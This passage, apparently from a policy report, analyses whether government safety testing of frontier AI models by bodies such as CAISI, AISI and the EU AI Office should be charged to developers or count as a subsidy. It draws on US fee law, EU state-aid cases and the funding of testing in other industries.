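Lower courts then had to decide how agencies could charge for work that helps both a company and the public. In 1976 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, told the FCC to exclude from its fees any expense that served an independent public interest. The court did not require the FCC to split every remaining cost between the licence holder and the public.

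The closest case to AI testing is *Engine Manufacturers Association v. EPA*, which the D.C. Circuit decided in 1994. A manufacturer may not sell an engine in the United States without a certificate that the engine meets emissions limits. The Environmental Protection Agency charged manufacturers for the programme that checks compliance. The manufacturers objected that the programme's purpose was cleaner air, so the public should bear its cost. The judges rejected this argument because the manufacturers received a specific benefit, permission to sell, and it did not matter that the public also gained.

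These rulings depend mostly on the word "independent", and none of the judges had AI in mind. A practical way to apply the word is to ask whether the public would still benefit from the test if there were no private recipient. Without manufacturers seeking certificates, the EPA would have no new engines to check, and the public would not get the cleaner air that certification brings. Because that public benefit comes through the private one, judges treat it as incidental.

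CAISI's work produces both sorts of benefit. When a developer repairs a flaw that CAISI reported, its users are safer, but only because the developer received the report. That benefit is incidental, like the clean air. By contrast, if CAISI tells the NSA that a new model can break into power stations, the NSA can act on the warning even if the developer never learns the result. Taxpayers are paying for a benefit of their own in that case, so a fee should not include its cost.

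"Incidental" has almost the opposite effect here than in the state cases. A company pays the full bill if a federal judge calls the public's gain incidental, whereas North Carolina's judges called the companies' gain incidental, upheld the spending and let the companies keep the money.

### Who would get the bill for four different tests

The case for a charge is clearest when a developer asks CAISI to test a model that it plans to launch next month and receives the only report. The developer requested the work and benefits first, while the public benefits only if the developer fixes the problems found. OMB gives the example of a customs inspection after normal working hours. The public benefits from customs inspections in general, but an importer who wants one at midnight should pay for it. A developer that wants a result in time for a launch is in much the same position. The Secretary could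 still waive the charge, and would have a reasonable argument for doing so if CAISI shared the findings with the security agencies.

Under the White House's June 2026 order, developers may also ask the government whether a model is powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision, so NIST's statute doesn't apply, but the 1952 Act and OMB's policy do. A yes mainly leads to a request for early access, so the answer is of little value to the developer and a fee for it would be hard to justify.

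If instead the government required the test, the argument for a fee would be much weaker. CAISI currently has no power to require one. If it did, a fee charged to a developer that had not asked for the test and received no permission in return would be close to a tax, which Douglas refused to let an agency impose. The public benefit would also be independent of the developer's, because the government would want the results even if the developer learned nothing from them. CAISI might still fairly charge for extra work that only helps the developer, such as weekly meetings with its engineers or repeated attacks on each new version of its safeguards.

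A test that a developer must pass before it can release a model most closely resembles the engine case, and a fee for it should survive a challenge. But the June order disclaims any such requirement, so officials can hardly charge a developer for permission to sell.

CAISI's test of Fable 5's new safeguards in June 2026 came closest in practice, since the government lifted its restrictions afterwards. But the Commerce Department had imposed them under export control law, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for processing an application for an export licence or other authorisation. Charging Anthropic for testing the safeguards as a condition of lifting the restrictions would probably have broken that ban, even though the company gained more from this test than from any other.

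CAISI also tests models without their makers' help. According to NIST, it assessed DeepSeek and Kimi K3, and then GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai is the one company that plainly should not be billed, even if someone could collect the money. It is identifiable, but it did not ask for the test, and publication could easily do its business more harm than good.

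These tests can cost the government more than a voluntary test, because CAISI must run the model itself. MeriTalk's *NIST seeks industry to host AI models for national security reviews* describes NIST's search for companies to host such models for CAISI's evaluations. Z.ai's American rivals gain from an unflattering report, but only as members of an industry, and *New England Power* rules out charging them on that basis. Taxpayers must therefore pay the whole cost, and the case for this is stronger here than anywhere else in CAISI's work.

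### Could anyone force CAISI to charge?

Even if losing customers to CAISI gave a private testing firm standing, the firm would probably lose its case. Section 275a gives the Secretary broad discretion to waive the charge based on "the interest of the Government", which leaves judges little to measure the decision against. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court considered a law that let the head of the CIA dismiss an employee whenever he thought it advisable in the interests of the United States. The Court held that this wording gave judges no standard to apply under the Administrative Procedure Act. A court might well read the waiver clause the same way.

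The firm's better argument would be that nobody made the determination section 275a requires. A judge can more easily decide whether an official took a required step than whether the official's judgment was right. But winning might achieve little, since the Secretary could promptly sign a waiver. A claim based only on OMB's policy would be weaker, because OMB wrote it to direct agencies, not to give rights to their competitors.

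Congress is the more realistic check. Its members can ask their auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), whether CAISI should charge, and the GAO publishes legal opinions on how agencies use money. Congress can also settle the matter through CAISI's budget, by requiring fees or by making clear that the tests are free.

### Whose money may pay for a test

Section 1301 of Title 31 allows agencies to spend an appropriation only on the purposes for which Congress made it. The GAO asks whether an expense is logically connected to the appropriation, whether any law forbids it and whether Congress has provided for it elsewhere. Testing frontier models easily meets these criteria because Congress set money aside for CAISI to do this kind of work.

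The purpose rule would not stop NIST from helping companies, either. One purpose in NIST's founding law is to "enhance the competitiveness of American industry". A test that mainly helped OpenAI win customers would be hard to defend under a strict state gift clause, but at NIST the same help to an American company serves a statutory purpose. This weakens any claim that CAISI misuses its budget when a developer gains from a test.

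The rule has more effect on the specialists whom other agencies lend to CAISI's taskforce. Each agency pays its own people, so the work must serve that agency's own purpose. The NSA has an obvious purpose in cyber, and the Energy Department has one in nuclear weapons. An agency without such a purpose could not simply lend staff to supplement CAISI's budget.

Another rule keeps agencies from expanding beyond the budgets Congress gave them. Under section 3302 of Title 31, officials must send money they receive for the government to the Treasury unless Congress has let the agency keep it. OMB repeats the rule for user fees, which normally go into the general fund. A fee deposited there would repay taxpayers but would not help CAISI run the next test.

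Section 275a gives NIST an exception, under which a charge may repay the "appropriation or fund bearing the cost of the services". If CAISI charged $355,000 for a test, it could probably use the money to replace what it had spent. The NSA could not do so under the 1952 Act alone. If the government wanted developers to pay for their own tests, it would therefore have a practical reason to have NIST run them.

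Help in kind raises the same concern. Testers need large amounts of computing, and Anthropic has offered the government some. If a company only runs its own model for testers to query, it is giving access to what is being tested, and the rule on outside money hardly applies. But computing that CAISI could use for other work would be a contribution to its budget, and CAISI would need legal authority to accept it. The Commerce Department has a general power to accept gifts of property, and NIST's research agreements offer another route. Under either, CAISI would still be in the awkward position of relying on a company it tests for equipment. A published fee that is the same for every developer would be cleaner.

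### Free work under a research agreement

Since 1986 Congress has let federal laboratories work with companies through cooperative research and development agreements, known as CRADAs. Under section 3710a of Title 15, the laboratory may contribute staff, services, equipment and facilities, whether or not the company pays it back. The company may contribute all of these as well as money, but the government may not give the company money.

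This is the clearest permission in federal law for a free test. Under such an agreement, a CAISI employee may spend a month attacking a developer's model at no charge, but CAISI may not give the developer money to hire its own testers. Courts in Arizona and Texas, by contrast, ask whether a free service is a disguised gift.

The permission covers only agreements for research or development that fits the laboratory's mission. CAISI signed one in March 2026 with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for computing on data that its owner keeps private. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes joint research on ways to evaluate a model when the model, the data or the test itself must stay confidential. That is plainly research, and anyone who tests models could use the results.

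Testing one company's product is harder to classify. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent was research by any ordinary definition, but running a finished benchmark on the tenth model in a row is closer to calibration. NIST has been careful about this distinction in its AI Consortium, a group of organisations that work with it on measurement methods and also sign CRADAs. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, members may use only one public description of the group, which includes the statement that NIST "does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium".

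It is unclear whether CAISI's agreements with the large developers are CRADAs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called the 2024 documents with OpenAI and Anthropic memoranda of understanding, and NIST's 2026 announcement simply calls the new ones agreements. NIST may not need a CRADA for them, because section 272 also lets it make contracts and "other transactions" on whatever terms it thinks appropriate for its work.

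The choice has small financial effects. Under section 278o of the U.S. Code, NIST may not charge a developer's engineers for using its research facilities when they work there as research associates, unless Congress expressly allows it. A company could thus use the government's testing equipment as well as its testers without paying for the equipment.

The choice affects secrecy much more. Under a CRADA, the laboratory may protect commercially sensitive results from public release, including under freedom of information law, for up to five years. Developers now replace their leading models within months, so the findings of a free test could stay secret for as long as anyone uses the model.

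## When is a free test a subsidy under European and British rules?

EU judges look first at how public money affects competition, whereas American state judges usually look first at what officials meant to achieve. At that stage of the EU test, a good purpose is no defence. A government that relieves one group of companies of a cost that others have to bear has probably granted "state aid", even if it wanted to stop people catching a fatal brain disease. Britain left the EU's system at the end of 2020, and its Subsidy Control Act 2022 keeps most of the EU definition but adds wider exceptions.

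A free safety test can be a subsidy under both European and British rules. Most AI testing now done in Europe probably falls outside those rules, though often for reasons that have little to do with how much the developer gains.

### What counts as state aid

Article 107(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers aid "granted by a Member State or through State resources in any form whatsoever". The aid must favour certain companies, distort or threaten to distort competition, and affect trade between member states. The European Commission's *Commission Notice on the notion of State aid* (2016) divides this definition into separate conditions, and a measure must meet all of them to count as state aid.

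Only an "undertaking" can receive aid. EU judges use the word for anyone who offers goods or services on a market, whatever their legal form or funding. A charity or part of a government department can therefore be an undertaking. An organisation can also be an undertaking for some of its activities and not for others. OpenAI is an undertaking when it sells ChatGPT subscriptions, but a university that trains a model only to study it probably is not.

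The aid must also come from the state, meaning that a government chose to give it and public money paid for it. If EU law requires a government to give a benefit and leaves it no discretion, lawyers attribute the benefit to the EU rather than to the government. Money that EU institutions award directly, without national officials having a say, is not state money either. This matters here because the EU does much of its AI testing itself.

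The company must then gain an advantage that it would not have had under normal market conditions. The advantage need not be cash. A free service counts, and so does paying a bill that the company would otherwise have had to pay. A service sold at the market price gives no advantage.

The advantage must be selective, so a benefit open to every business in the country does not count. The condition about trade and competition is easy to meet for any product that companies sell across borders, including AI models.

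A government can legally give aid, but it normally has to notify the Commission first and wait for approval. The Commission often approves aid that serves a recognised aim and does limited harm to competition. A public purpose counts at this stage. EU regulations exempt many kinds of small or routine aid from this requirement. But if a government gives aid without approval and the Commission later finds it incompatible with the single market, the recipient has to repay it with interest.

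### Belgium's free cattle tests

The closest precedent to a free AI test concerns bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, which can kill people who eat infected beef. From January 2001, Belgian producers needed a BSE test for every animal older than 30 months, or 24 months for emergency slaughter, before they could sell the meat. Slaughterhouses ordered the tests, and laboratories ran them and billed the state.

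The treasury paid the whole cost in 2001. Two public agencies then advanced the money until late 2004, while the government worked out a permanent system. One of them advanced about €67 million.

The European Commission's guidelines let governments pay up to 100% of the cost of such tests, but capped support for compulsory tests at €40 each from January 2003. Belgium exceeded the cap for the next eighteen months, and in 2011 the Commission ordered it to recover the excess, about €6.6 million.

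Belgium went to court, arguing that none of the money was aid, mainly because the tests protected public health. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 27 July 2011* (2011) records that Belgium cited two older judgments on the free movement of goods, in which judges had said that a public authority must itself pay for health controls. Belgium reasoned that a cost the authority must pay can't be one that a company normally bears. It also pointed out that EU law made the tests compulsory without settling who should pay for them, so each country could choose.

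The General Court, the EU's lower court, rejected this in 2015. It found that the funding relieved companies of costs they should bear in the ordinary course of business, according to Ferla and Chanter's *Kingdom of Belgium v European Commission* (2015). Belgium appealed, and the Court of Justice upheld the ruling on 30 June 2016 in *Belgium v Commission*.

Lexxion's *Selectivity of Health Tests* quotes the judges' reasoning on advantage. They reasoned that when the law places a duty on a regulated business, the cost of performing it is a normal cost of the business, even though the duty is publicly imposed and a government is free to pay for it. The public health aim did not alter this, because Article 107(1) does not distinguish state measures by "their causes or their aims but defines them in relation to their effects".

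The Commission also had to show that the scheme was selective, meaning that it favoured some companies over others in a comparable position. This was harder, because every beef producer in Belgium got the tests free. The Commission compared beef producers with companies in other industries that had to test their products before selling them and paid for the tests themselves. Belgium replied that tests differ too much between industries, in their nature, purpose, cost and timing, for the comparison to be valid. The judges called this argument "ineffective", because the aid was the funding, not the tests.

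Pechstein's *Der Fall Belgien ./. Kommission* (2020), a German casebook note, points out that the choice of comparison group decided the case. If the judges had looked only at the beef industry, they would probably have found nothing selective. One weakness in the ruling is that the judges relied partly on Belgium never having disputed that other industries lacked free tests. A government that paid for compulsory testing across many industries might have a better case, though I know of none that does so on that scale for frontier technology.

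The other Belgian ruling, the Court of Justice's *Commission v Belgium* (2017), concerned recovering the money from the recipients. Belgium had not done so and argued that it did not have to. It proposed to divide the €6.6 million equally among six trades, from cattle farmers to retailers, and then among all the companies in each, which would have made every company's portion small enough to fall under the exemption for minor aid. The judges refused because a government has to find out who actually benefited, and they suggested that Belgium ask the laboratories.

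Some details of the case carry over to AI testing. The state had paid the laboratories and never the farmers, but this made no difference, just as it made none to Arizona's judges when public money went to a third party. The farmers owed the money even though they had not asked the state to go over the cap. From December 2004 producers paid a fee of €10.70 for each animal. The Commission held that this part of the cost was not aid, because the producers were buying a service at a market price, and that only the remainder counted as aid. Under the system that began in 2006, a test cost €44.08 in all.

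### Inspection as an exercise of public power

Another line of cases seems to point the other way. In the best-known one, the port authority in Genoa set up a compulsory service to watch for oil and chemical spills in its oil port, and gave a private company, SEPG, the exclusive right to run it. SEPG charged each ship according to its tonnage and cargo. Diego Calì & Figli, which shipped acetone and other petrochemicals, refused to pay a bill of 8.7 million lire, or about €4,500. It had never asked for the service, and its ships carried their own anti-pollution equipment.

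In *Diego Calì & Figli Srl v Servizi Ecologici Porto di Genova SpA* (SEPG) (1997), Calì argued that SEPG was abusing a monopoly, but the Court of Justice held that competition law did not apply. Watching for pollution was one of the state's essential functions, so it was not an economic activity, even though a private company did the work and the ships paid for it. The judges distinguished this from cleaning up spills, which polluters had to pay for and which was not part of the dispute.

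The Court extended the idea in 2009. Selex, a maker of air traffic systems, complained that Eurocontrol, the intergovernmental body for air navigation safety, had abused a dominant position. One disputed activity was Eurocontrol's advice to national authorities buying equipment. The lower court had thought this was an ordinary business service, since the authorities could do without it. The Court of Justice held that the advice was an exercise of public power because it served air safety, even if it was optional and only some countries asked for it. In a passage reproduced in IPPT's *Selex v Commission* (2009), the judges also accept the lack of any charge as a sign that Eurocontrol's management of its intellectual property was not economic.

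A government institute that tests AI models for dangerous abilities closely resembles the watchers in Genoa. It would probably not be an undertaking while it did that work, so the money it receives would not be aid to the institute. This is open to some doubt because the Commission notes that an activity can become economic over time, and that a public body's choice to do a job in-house does not make the job non-economic if private firms are willing and able to do it. SecureBio and Irregular already sell AI testing.

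But *Calì* and *Selex* are about the tester, and the Belgian case is about the company whose product is tested. An inspector may be exercising public power while the company he inspects saves money.

Whether a free test saves a company money depends mainly on who was responsible for the test. In Belgium the law required producers to have their cattle tested, so the state was paying the producers' costs. An authority that runs checks for its own purposes isn't covering a company's costs. The Commission seems to have drawn this distinction in 2005, when it found that funding the Belgian food safety agency's general random controls was not aid, but funding part of the compulsory BSE tests was.

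### The AI Office and the developers' own duty to test

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in several American laws. Article 92 lets the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, evaluate such models itself, either to check compliance when the developer's documents are not enough or to investigate risks to the EU as a whole. The Office may appoint outside experts, and a developer that refuses access to its model risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose such fines on these developers since August 2026.

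An Article 92 evaluation is almost certainly not state aid. The money comes from the EU budget, which the Commission spends directly, so no member state is involved. Even if a member state were paying, the evaluation would still be the authority's own check. A developer under investigation is in the same position as the ships in Calì, except that it is not charged. The AI Act has no equivalent of the annual fee that the Commission charges the largest online platforms for supervising them.

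The AI Office also buys testing. In 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million in total to help it assess risks such as biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, and to supply software for testing AI agents. The contractors compete openly for the work, so they should receive no more than a market price. The judges in *Selex* held that buying something for a public task is not an economic activity if the task itself is not economic. The developers get nothing from these contracts unless the Office passes on findings they would otherwise have paid for.

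The Belgian precedent applies when a member state does the developer's own testing. In a hypothetical example, France's national AI evaluation institute, INESIA, spends €800,000 red-teaming a new model from the French developer Mistral, and Mistral uses the report to show that it has met its duties under Article 55. French taxpayers have paid for something the law required Mistral to do. Mistral might gain more than the cost of the tests, because the code of practice that most leading developers have signed also calls for them to use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

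France could argue that the test protected the public from a dangerous model, but the same kind of argument failed for Belgium. France would also have no comparison group to help it show that the aid wasn't selective, since judges normally presume that aid to a single company is selective once they have found an advantage. It would have to notify the Commission, find an exemption, or charge Mistral the market price. If INESIA instead chose the model for its own reasons, tested it on its own timetable and published what it found, France would have a much better case that the test was public surveillance, like watching the harbour.

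Before the AI Act, no European law required a developer to test a frontier model, so a free test could not relieve it of a legal duty. The Act created that duty, so a government that provides a free test can now be covering a cost that the law places on the developer. Arizona's rule on existing legal duties has a similar effect.

### Discounted laboratories and free sandboxes

The EU and its member states also subsidise testing for smaller companies, and here they mostly admit that it is aid. Since 2023 they have jointly funded four networks of testing and experimentation facilities, with more than €220 million in total. The networks cover farming and food, healthcare, manufacturing, and cities. A start-up whose AI system spots tumours on scans can try it in a real hospital setting before selling it.

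National money pays for about half, so the state is involved, and a small firm that pays less than the market price benefits. The discounts are lawful because the EU exempts them. Its general exemption regulation lets governments cover part of what a small firm spends on innovation support, including testing, and in some cases all of it up to a ceiling. A separate rule exempts minor aid, currently up to €300,000 per company from one member state over three years. Belgium invoked an earlier version of that rule. These exemptions would do little for a frontier developer, because the innovation exemption is only for small and medium-sized firms and €300,000 would cover little of the testing for a model like GPT-6 Astra. The facilities also test products for particular industries, not the general-purpose models that worry AISI.

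In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops and tests an AI system under a regulator's supervision before putting it on the market. The AI Act required every member state to have at least one sandbox by August 2026, free to small firms except for unusual costs. A firm that completes the programme benefits by receiving a report it can use to help prove that its product complies with the law.

Free access to a sandbox for small firms may still not be state aid. The Act itself provides for it, so a government that only follows the rule has a good argument that the EU is responsible for the benefit. Belgium could not argue this about its cattle tests, because EU law required the tests but let each country decide who paid. Much of the work in a sandbox is also regulatory advice, which after *Selex* can be an exercise of public power even when firms don't have to seek it. The argument that free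 access is not aid weakens if the authority adds things a firm would otherwise buy, such as large amounts of computing.

In May 2026 the European Parliament and member states agreed on amendments to the AI Act, mainly to delay its rules for high-risk systems such as those used in hiring. The deal gave member states another year, until August 2027, to open their sandboxes, and extended some privileges of small firms to somewhat larger ones. It kept developers' duty to evaluate their most capable models and the AI Office's power to evaluate them too.

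The Commission's original proposal for the amendments, from November 2025, would have had the Commission arrange the pre-market tests that certain high-risk systems built on a company's own general-purpose model needed for approval, and would have made the company pay for them. The Commission never suggested a fee for Article 92 investigations, which no developer asks for.

### The British definition

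The Subsidy Control Act 2022 defines a subsidy as financial assistance that a public authority gives from public resources. The assistance must confer an economic advantage on one or more enterprises, benefit them over others, and be capable of affecting competition or investment within the UK, or trade or investment with other countries. The Act counts providing services as financial assistance. There is no advantage if the company could have got the same terms on the market.

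A British authority can give most subsidies without anyone's approval, but it must judge for itself whether each one is consistent with seven principles in the Act. The subsidy should remedy a market failure or an unfairness, be proportionate, change what the recipient does, and do more good than harm. Under the principle that addresses additionality, subsidies "should not normally compensate for the costs the beneficiary would have funded" without them.

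A competitor can challenge a subsidy before the Competition Appeal Tribunal, usually within a month, and the tribunal can order the authority to recover the money. No one appears to have brought a case there about AI testing.

### Would AISI's tests count?

AISI's tests of OpenAI's safeguards easily meet most of the definition of a subsidy. AISI spends public money, £66 million a year in total, and its red-teaming is a service that only a handful of companies receive. OpenAI is American, but the Act does not limit subsidies to British companies, and a foreign developer that sells to British customers affects competition in Britain. If the tests do give OpenAI an advantage, most of it goes to shareholders abroad, which is slightly uncomfortable.

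The main dispute would be over whether free testing gives the developer an advantage. Britain has no general law that obliges developers to test frontier models, so AISI is not relieving them of a cost that British law imposes. But a company can also gain an advantage by getting a free service that it would otherwise have had to buy. OpenAI used AISI's reports to fix products it was about to launch, and it pays outside firms for related work. OpenAI also sells in the EU, where it must evaluate its models, so AISI's findings might save it money there.

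AISI could answer that it trades on fair terms, since the developer supplies early access, staff time and special versions of its models. Some nonprofit testers work on similar terms. METR, for example, has evaluated several companies' models without payment. But donors fund METR, so its unpaid work is weak evidence of what a commercial tester would accept.

As in the EU, the better answer is that AISI tests models for the government. That answer fits its published evaluation of Mythos Preview better than its repeated attacks on OpenAI's prototypes. The institute says it aims to help developers strengthen their systems, which comes close to describing a service to them.

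If some of AISI's work is a subsidy, the Act's requirements still do not apply to any part given to safeguard national security. Neither American state constitutions nor Article 107(1) contains so simple an exemption. National security is one of the institute's stated aims, and tests for biological weapons and cyberattacks fit the exemption easily. It would be hard to apply to AISI's research on people's emotional reliance on chatbots, but that research is less likely to be a subsidy because it is mostly about users and gives no developer a private report.

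The exemption for small amounts is less useful. An authority may give a company up to £315,000 over about three years with few formalities, but must tell the company in writing beforehand. Dividing AISI's whole budget by its 100 or more technical staff gives at most £660,000 a year per person. At that rate, four people working for six weeks would cost up to about £305,000. The true figure must be lower, because the budget also pays for grants and computing, but several months of work with one developer could well exceed the limit.

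Without the security exemption, AISI would have the most trouble with the principle against subsidising costs the company would have funded anyway. It would have to show that its tests added something, which would be hard where OpenAI had already hired SecureBio or Irregular to look for the same flaws.

The most likely challenger would be a British firm that sells AI testing. In 2024 the government counted 524 firms in the country's AI assurance market. Few of them could have done AISI's work on GPT-5, so most would struggle to show that they had lost anything, though a small firm specialising in red-teaming might be able to.

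### The Treasury's rule on charging

Even if no test were a subsidy, a separate British rule would apply. Under *Managing Public Money*, the Treasury's handbook for departments, public bodies are normally expected to charge the full cost of a service, including overheads and the cost of capital as well as salaries. A department that wants to charge less should have a reason and the Treasury's agreement. The rule resembles the American policy on special benefits. It is administrative guidance, so a developer's competitor could not easily enforce it in court.

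As in the United States, the rule depends on whether AISI is providing a service. If it is doing research for ministers, it has no customer to bill. If it is helping a developer finish its safeguards before a launch, the Treasury's default is that the developer pays. Nothing prevents AISI from splitting a project, doing the evaluation at public expense and charging for the extra rounds of attack and repair.

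Charging for tests would also need a legal basis. The British government cannot impose a compulsory fee without Parliament's authority, and Parliament has not given AISI any powers of its own. A price agreed with the developer by contract would be simpler, and *Managing Public Money* allows for services that customers choose to buy.

The government does not appear to have said publicly why AISI does not charge. One possible reason is access, because developers can refuse to take part and a bill would give them another excuse. A law that compelled developers to hand over their models would remove that obstacle, and AISI could then charge. Another possible reason is independence, since an institute that depended on OpenAI's fees would find it harder to publish bad news about OpenAI's models. In that case, the government could collect the money centrally and pay AISI as it does now. Ministers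 may also simply regard the tests as national security work, for which they would not expect to charge. The taxpayer should then presumably go on paying regardless of what the developer gains, and the Treasury could put that in writing.

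## How have other industries paid for safety testing of private products?

Governments have tested private companies' products in other industries for more than a century, and they have divided the cost between taxpayers and companies in different ways. American taxpayers pay the inspectors who check that beef is safe to eat, but meat packers pay the graders who decide whether it is Prime. Taxpayers also pay for crash tests of new cars. Drug companies and nuclear power stations cover much of the cost of their American regulators, and the largest online platforms pay the European Commission to supervise them. Officials usually justify these choices by asking who benefits, though the same reasoning could often have justified the opposite choice.

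### Meat and cars, where taxpayers pay for the basic test

A U.S. plant that sells meat across state lines must have a federal inspector, while one that sells only within its state can use a state inspector, according to the U.S. Department of Agriculture (USDA) Economic Research Service's *User-Fee Financing of USDA Meat and Poultry Inspection*. Congress gives USDA roughly $1.2 billion a year for its inspection service, which also covers poultry and eggs. Under *21 U.S.C. § 695*, the federal government pays for everything except overtime and holiday work, so a packer that runs a late shift pays for the inspector's extra hours.

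Grading is voluntary. For a fee, a USDA grader examines the carcass and decides whether the packer may label it Prime, Choice or Select. Packers are willing to pay because Prime beef sells for more. A publicly funded inspector may examine the same carcass. The usual explanation for the difference in funding is that shoppers can't see bacteria in a steak and need someone to check for them, whereas a grade mostly helps the packer get a better price.

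Congress also once made meatpackers pay for inspection. A law of 30 July 1947 charged them retroactively from 1 July. Its supporters expected the charge to remove the money for meat inspection from the annual budget, according to a federal court's account in *Combs v. United States* (1951). The charge lasted one year. The U.S. Congress' *An Act Relating to the meat-inspection service of the Department of Agriculture* (1948) returned the cost to the United States without stating a reason. Presidents of both parties have since proposed fees, and Congress has refused them.

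OMB's policy on user fees could support either charging meatpackers for inspection or funding it publicly, as USDA economists explained, because the choice depends on whether the packer or the public gets the main benefit. Packers can't sell across state lines without inspection, which makes it look much like the engine certificates that US courts let the EPA charge for. In the EU, free inspection might need the Commission's approval, since Belgium's free cattle tests counted as state aid. In the US, Congress settled who pays for meat inspection by statute.

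The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has published crash-test results for car buyers since the late 1970s. It buys new cars from dealers so that manufacturers cannot send specially strengthened ones. Its contractors then crash the cars, and NHTSA gives each model up to five stars, which the manufacturer must print on the window sticker. Each crash wrecks a car, and the average new car in the United States now costs about $50,000.

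NHTSA pays this cost because it chooses the cars and rates them to help buyers. Manufacturers pay for their own tests when they certify that a car meets the legal minimum standards. They also pay when they ask NHTSA to rate a model it didn't choose. Who pays therefore depends mostly on who wanted the test. Insurers, who pay claims after crashes, fund separate American ratings through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.

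### Medicines, where companies pay for a faster answer

Taxpayers funded the review of new drugs by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) until 1992. By then many people were concerned that approvals took too long, according to Wolfe (2014), a physician and long-standing critic of the agency. Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which companies would pay the FDA to hire more reviewers and the FDA would accept goals for how quickly it reached a decision.

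In fiscal 2027 a drug company pays the FDA $4,600,753 to submit an application that requires clinical data, and half as much for one that doesn't, according to the agency's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. It also pays a "program" fee of $416,857 a year for an approved product. The FDA starts from a base of $1.515 billion in drug fee revenue, almost 6% more than the year before, according to *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* by RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. It sets the rates by comparing the resources it needs with the number of applications it expects. Fees of all kinds supply about half of the agency's budget, RAPS's *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees* reported in 2025. Most of the fee programmes lapse unless Congress renews them by the end of September 2027.

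Drug companies benefit from faster FDA review because a drug earns most of its money while its patent lasts, and each month of waiting means lost sales. A company owes the review fee whether the FDA approves or rejects its drug. For the first ten years, the FDA could not spend fee money on monitoring medicines already on sale, so taxpayers paid for that work. Congress later relaxed this limit. Congress lets the FDA collect the fees only if ordinary appropriations stay above a set floor, so that industry money adds to public money instead of replacing it.

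### Reactors and platforms, where companies pay for general oversight

American user-fee law does not let an agency bill companies merely for belonging to a regulated industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can do so because Congress passed a special law allowing it. The NRC must recover about 100% of its budget, apart from some excluded costs, from the companies it regulates, according to its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025).

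The NRC's budget for fiscal 2026 is $971.5 million. According to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees*, $152.6 million of that falls outside the rule, so taxpayers pay about 16%. The NRC collects the other $818.8 million through hourly and annual fees. When its staff work on one company's application or plant, the company pays $337 an hour for most work, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC news*. Those bills should raise about $188 million. The remaining $631 million or so, more than three-quarters of the fee money, comes from annual fees, which cover general costs that the NRC cannot trace to one company. Each operating reactor owes $5.55 million a year.

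Taxpayers fund some regulatory work when those who benefit from it are too new or too few to cover the cost. The NRC (2026) expanded this relief for small facilities, such as research reactors and plants that make medical isotopes. Most licensees in that group are exempt from annual fees, and without this relief the few who pay would face large and unstable bills. Applicants for advanced reactors pay a reduced rate of $154 an hour, and under the latest rule they and other applicants know in advance the most they can owe.

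Since 2023, the European Commission has supervised online services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU under the Digital Services Act, a law on illegal content and other online risks. It charges these services a fee for the supervision. In 2024 it charged €58.2 million for the following year's work (Kroet, 2025). In 2025 it charged €54.8 million, and every company paid on time, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

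The same accounts show which work the Commission funds through fees. In 2025 it spent €46.1 million on the Act. Fees covered the €42.6 million spent on supervising the designated services. The other €3.6 million came from the EU budget because it paid for general policy guidance, checks on national laws and help with enforcement against smaller services. Most of the benefit from supervising Facebook presumably goes to its users and the public, but the Commission decides who pays based on whose conduct creates the work, regardless of who benefits.

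A platform's share depends on its number of monthly users and is capped at 0.05% of its worldwide profit, so a company that made a loss pays nothing. Meta and TikTok sued, complaining that the method produced disproportionate fees, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

They won in September 2025, but only on a procedural point. The Commission had distrusted the user numbers that companies reported, because each company counted differently and some kept their figures confidential. It had instead bought estimates from two data firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, and applied one method to everyone. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the EU General Court accepted that a common method was fair, since the fee depends on how platforms compare with each other. But the Commission had attached the method to each company's bill, and the court ruled that it should have put it in a "delegated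 act", a kind of regulation on which it must consult national experts and to which the European Parliament and the member states can object.

The judges annulled TikTok's bill but kept it in effect for up to 12 months after the judgment becomes final. They had found nothing wrong with the duty to pay, and an immediate refund to TikTok and others could have left the Commission without money to supervise anyone. The Commission appealed in both cases. By March 2026, eleven cases over the fees were pending, brought by companies including Meta, TikTok, Google, Amazon and Zalando.

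The Commission has also found its costs hard to predict. It expected to spend €58.2 million of the platforms' money in 2025 but spent €15.7 million less, largely because it hired staff later than planned. According to the European Commission's *Overview of elements accounted for the estimation* (2026), the unspent money will reduce the bill for 2027 from €58.5 million to €42.9 million.

### Do fees change how a regulator behaves?

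Most of the evidence comes from medicines, because researchers can compare drugs approved before and after 1992, or close to a deadline and far from it. Reviews certainly got faster, by 50% according to Olson's *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?* She noted that patients got new medicines sooner and that companies could sell them earlier in the life of the patent.

The 1992 law gave the FDA more staff, set deadlines, and made the agency depend on the industry for part of its income, so comparing the years before and after cannot show which of these changes mattered.

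Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, found in a 2008 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the FDA was 3.4 times as likely to approve a drug in the two months before the deadline set by Congress as at any other time. He also found that 14% of the 97 drugs approved just before the deadline later left the market for safety reasons or had to carry a "black box", the FDA's strongest warning, compared with 3% of the other 216, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

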